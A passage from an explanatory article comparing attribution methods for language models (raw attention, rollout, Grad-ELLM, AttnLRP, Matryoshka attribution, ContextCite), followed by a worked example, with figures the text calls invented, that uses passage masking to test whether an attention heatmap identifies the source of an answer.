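| LTP | 28.1 | 74.8 | 30.2 |

Raw attention did well here. Average attention came close to LTP on reading comprehension, and last-layer attention came second on the other two tasks. Rollout, which is biased towards early tokens, did much worse than either. In reading comprehension, the answer usually depends on one short span, which heads can attend to directly. In film reviews, the evidence is spread over many words, and every method except LTP did poorly.

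The test favored attention in one respect because it never removed the start-of-text token, which usually acts as a sink. It masked only the supporting paragraph or the review, or skipped special tokens. It also used the correct next token as the output instead of the model's own prediction. Together with the poor result for Phi-3.5-mini, these scores suggest that the quality of average attention depends on the model and the task.

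Grad-ELLM, Huang and Chan's method, also ranks input tokens. It multiplies each token's value vector by the gradient of the output and by a flattened version of its attention scores. It led in average comprehensiveness but scored slightly below raw attention on sufficiency for both models. When the models had to write text, Grad-ELLM's comprehensiveness was lower than attention's on questions about why something happened in a story (0.65 and 0.59 for the two models, compared with 0.75 and 0.63) and only 0.01 higher on biographies.

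AttnLRP adapts layer-wise relevance propagation to transformers by changing how gradients pass through their parts, including the softmax. It can score input tokens, but *Matryoshka attribution*, published in September 2026, tested it on internal components. The Matryoshka method uses gradient descent to learn a score for each component, so that keeping the high-scoring components preserves the model's original behavior. Each training step draws a random number *k*, keeps roughly the *k* highest-scored components, and replaces the rest with their values from a different input. The Matryoshka method outperformed AttnLRP and the other methods tested, and its average score on the public leaderboard of the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark was 5.6, compared with 1.95 for the runner-up.

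That score measures a difference in raw scores, which has no upper limit, so it can exceed 1 and is not a percentage. It shows how well a method finds the parts of a model that produce a behavior, not whether the method would highlight the right words in a prompt. Despite its name, the "Attn-only" baseline, which does very well in Jantsch and colleagues' component tests, ranks heads by the size of their outputs, not by attention weights.

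Methods that resemble the test score better on it with passages too, as LIME did with words. Trinh and colleagues compared four methods that don't use attention weights. On HotpotQA with Qwen3-8B, removing the passage segment ranked first by AttriBoT, which approximates leave-one-out, lowered the log-probability by 92. Removing the segment ranked first by ContextCite, which fits a linear model to random removals, lowered it by 45. But ContextCite had the higher linear datamodeling score (LDS), 0.87 against 0.85, which measures how well a method predicts the effects of random removals. A validator who wants to know how attention compares with these methods should report both measures.

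### A sample check with five passages

All figures in this example are invented. A user asks when a bridge reopened, and the prompt contains five passages. The model answers "It reopened in 1987." The interface shows an attention heatmap, averaged over all heads and answer tokens with the sink removed, and presents the darkest passage as the source.

Before masking anything, the validator writes down a criterion. The answer depended on a passage if masking that passage, either alone or with one other passage already masked, lowers the answer's log-probability by at least 1. A drop of 1 reduces the probability to 37% of its previous value.

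The answer's log-probability is −0.4 with all five passages and −9.4 with none. The passages therefore raise it by 9.0, which indicates that the model did not produce the answer from its training alone. The answer is a single sentence with no reasoning before it, so the validator can score all of it at once. Blocking attention to each passage in turn gives these results.

| Passage | Attention share | Fall when masked alone |
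|---|---|---|
| 1. How the bridge was built | 0.38 | 0.2 |
| 2. News report of the reopening | 0.22 | 0.6 |
| 3. Bus timetable | 0.09 | 0.0 |
| 4. Council minutes with the reopening date | 0.19 | 0.5 |
| 5. A nearby tunnel | 0.12 | 0.1 |

No passage meets the criterion on its own, even though the run without passages showed that the answer depends on at least one of them. Masking passages in pairs explains this result. Masking passages 2 and 4 together lowers the log-probability by 8.1, which is 7.6 more than masking passage 4 alone. Masking passage 1 in addition to any other passage adds at most 0.3 to the drop.

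The validator then keeps one passage at a time. Passages 2 and 4, which both contain the date, restore 94% and 90% of the gain on their own. Passage 1, which has the darkest shading, restores 6%.

The validator swaps passage 1 with passage 5 to see why passage 1 is shaded so dark. Passage 1's attention share falls to 0.16, and passage 5, which now comes first, gets 0.33. The effects of masking hardly change, so much of passage 1's shading evidently came from its position.

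The attention ranking as a whole seems to match the masking results better than its top passage does. Spearman's ρ between the attention shares and the effects of masking single passages is 0.7. But two unrelated rankings of five items reach 0.7 about 12% of the time, so this is weak evidence for the heatmap.

The answer depended on the reopening date, which passages 2 and 4 both supplied, and the interface cited the wrong source. It is impossible to tell from the masked runs which of the two passages the model used when both were present, so a corrected interface should cite both. One answer is also too little evidence to judge whether average attention is a poor guide in this model. To find out, the validator would repeat the check on a few hundred questions and compare how often the darkest passage, a randomly chosen passage and the first passage each meet the criterion.
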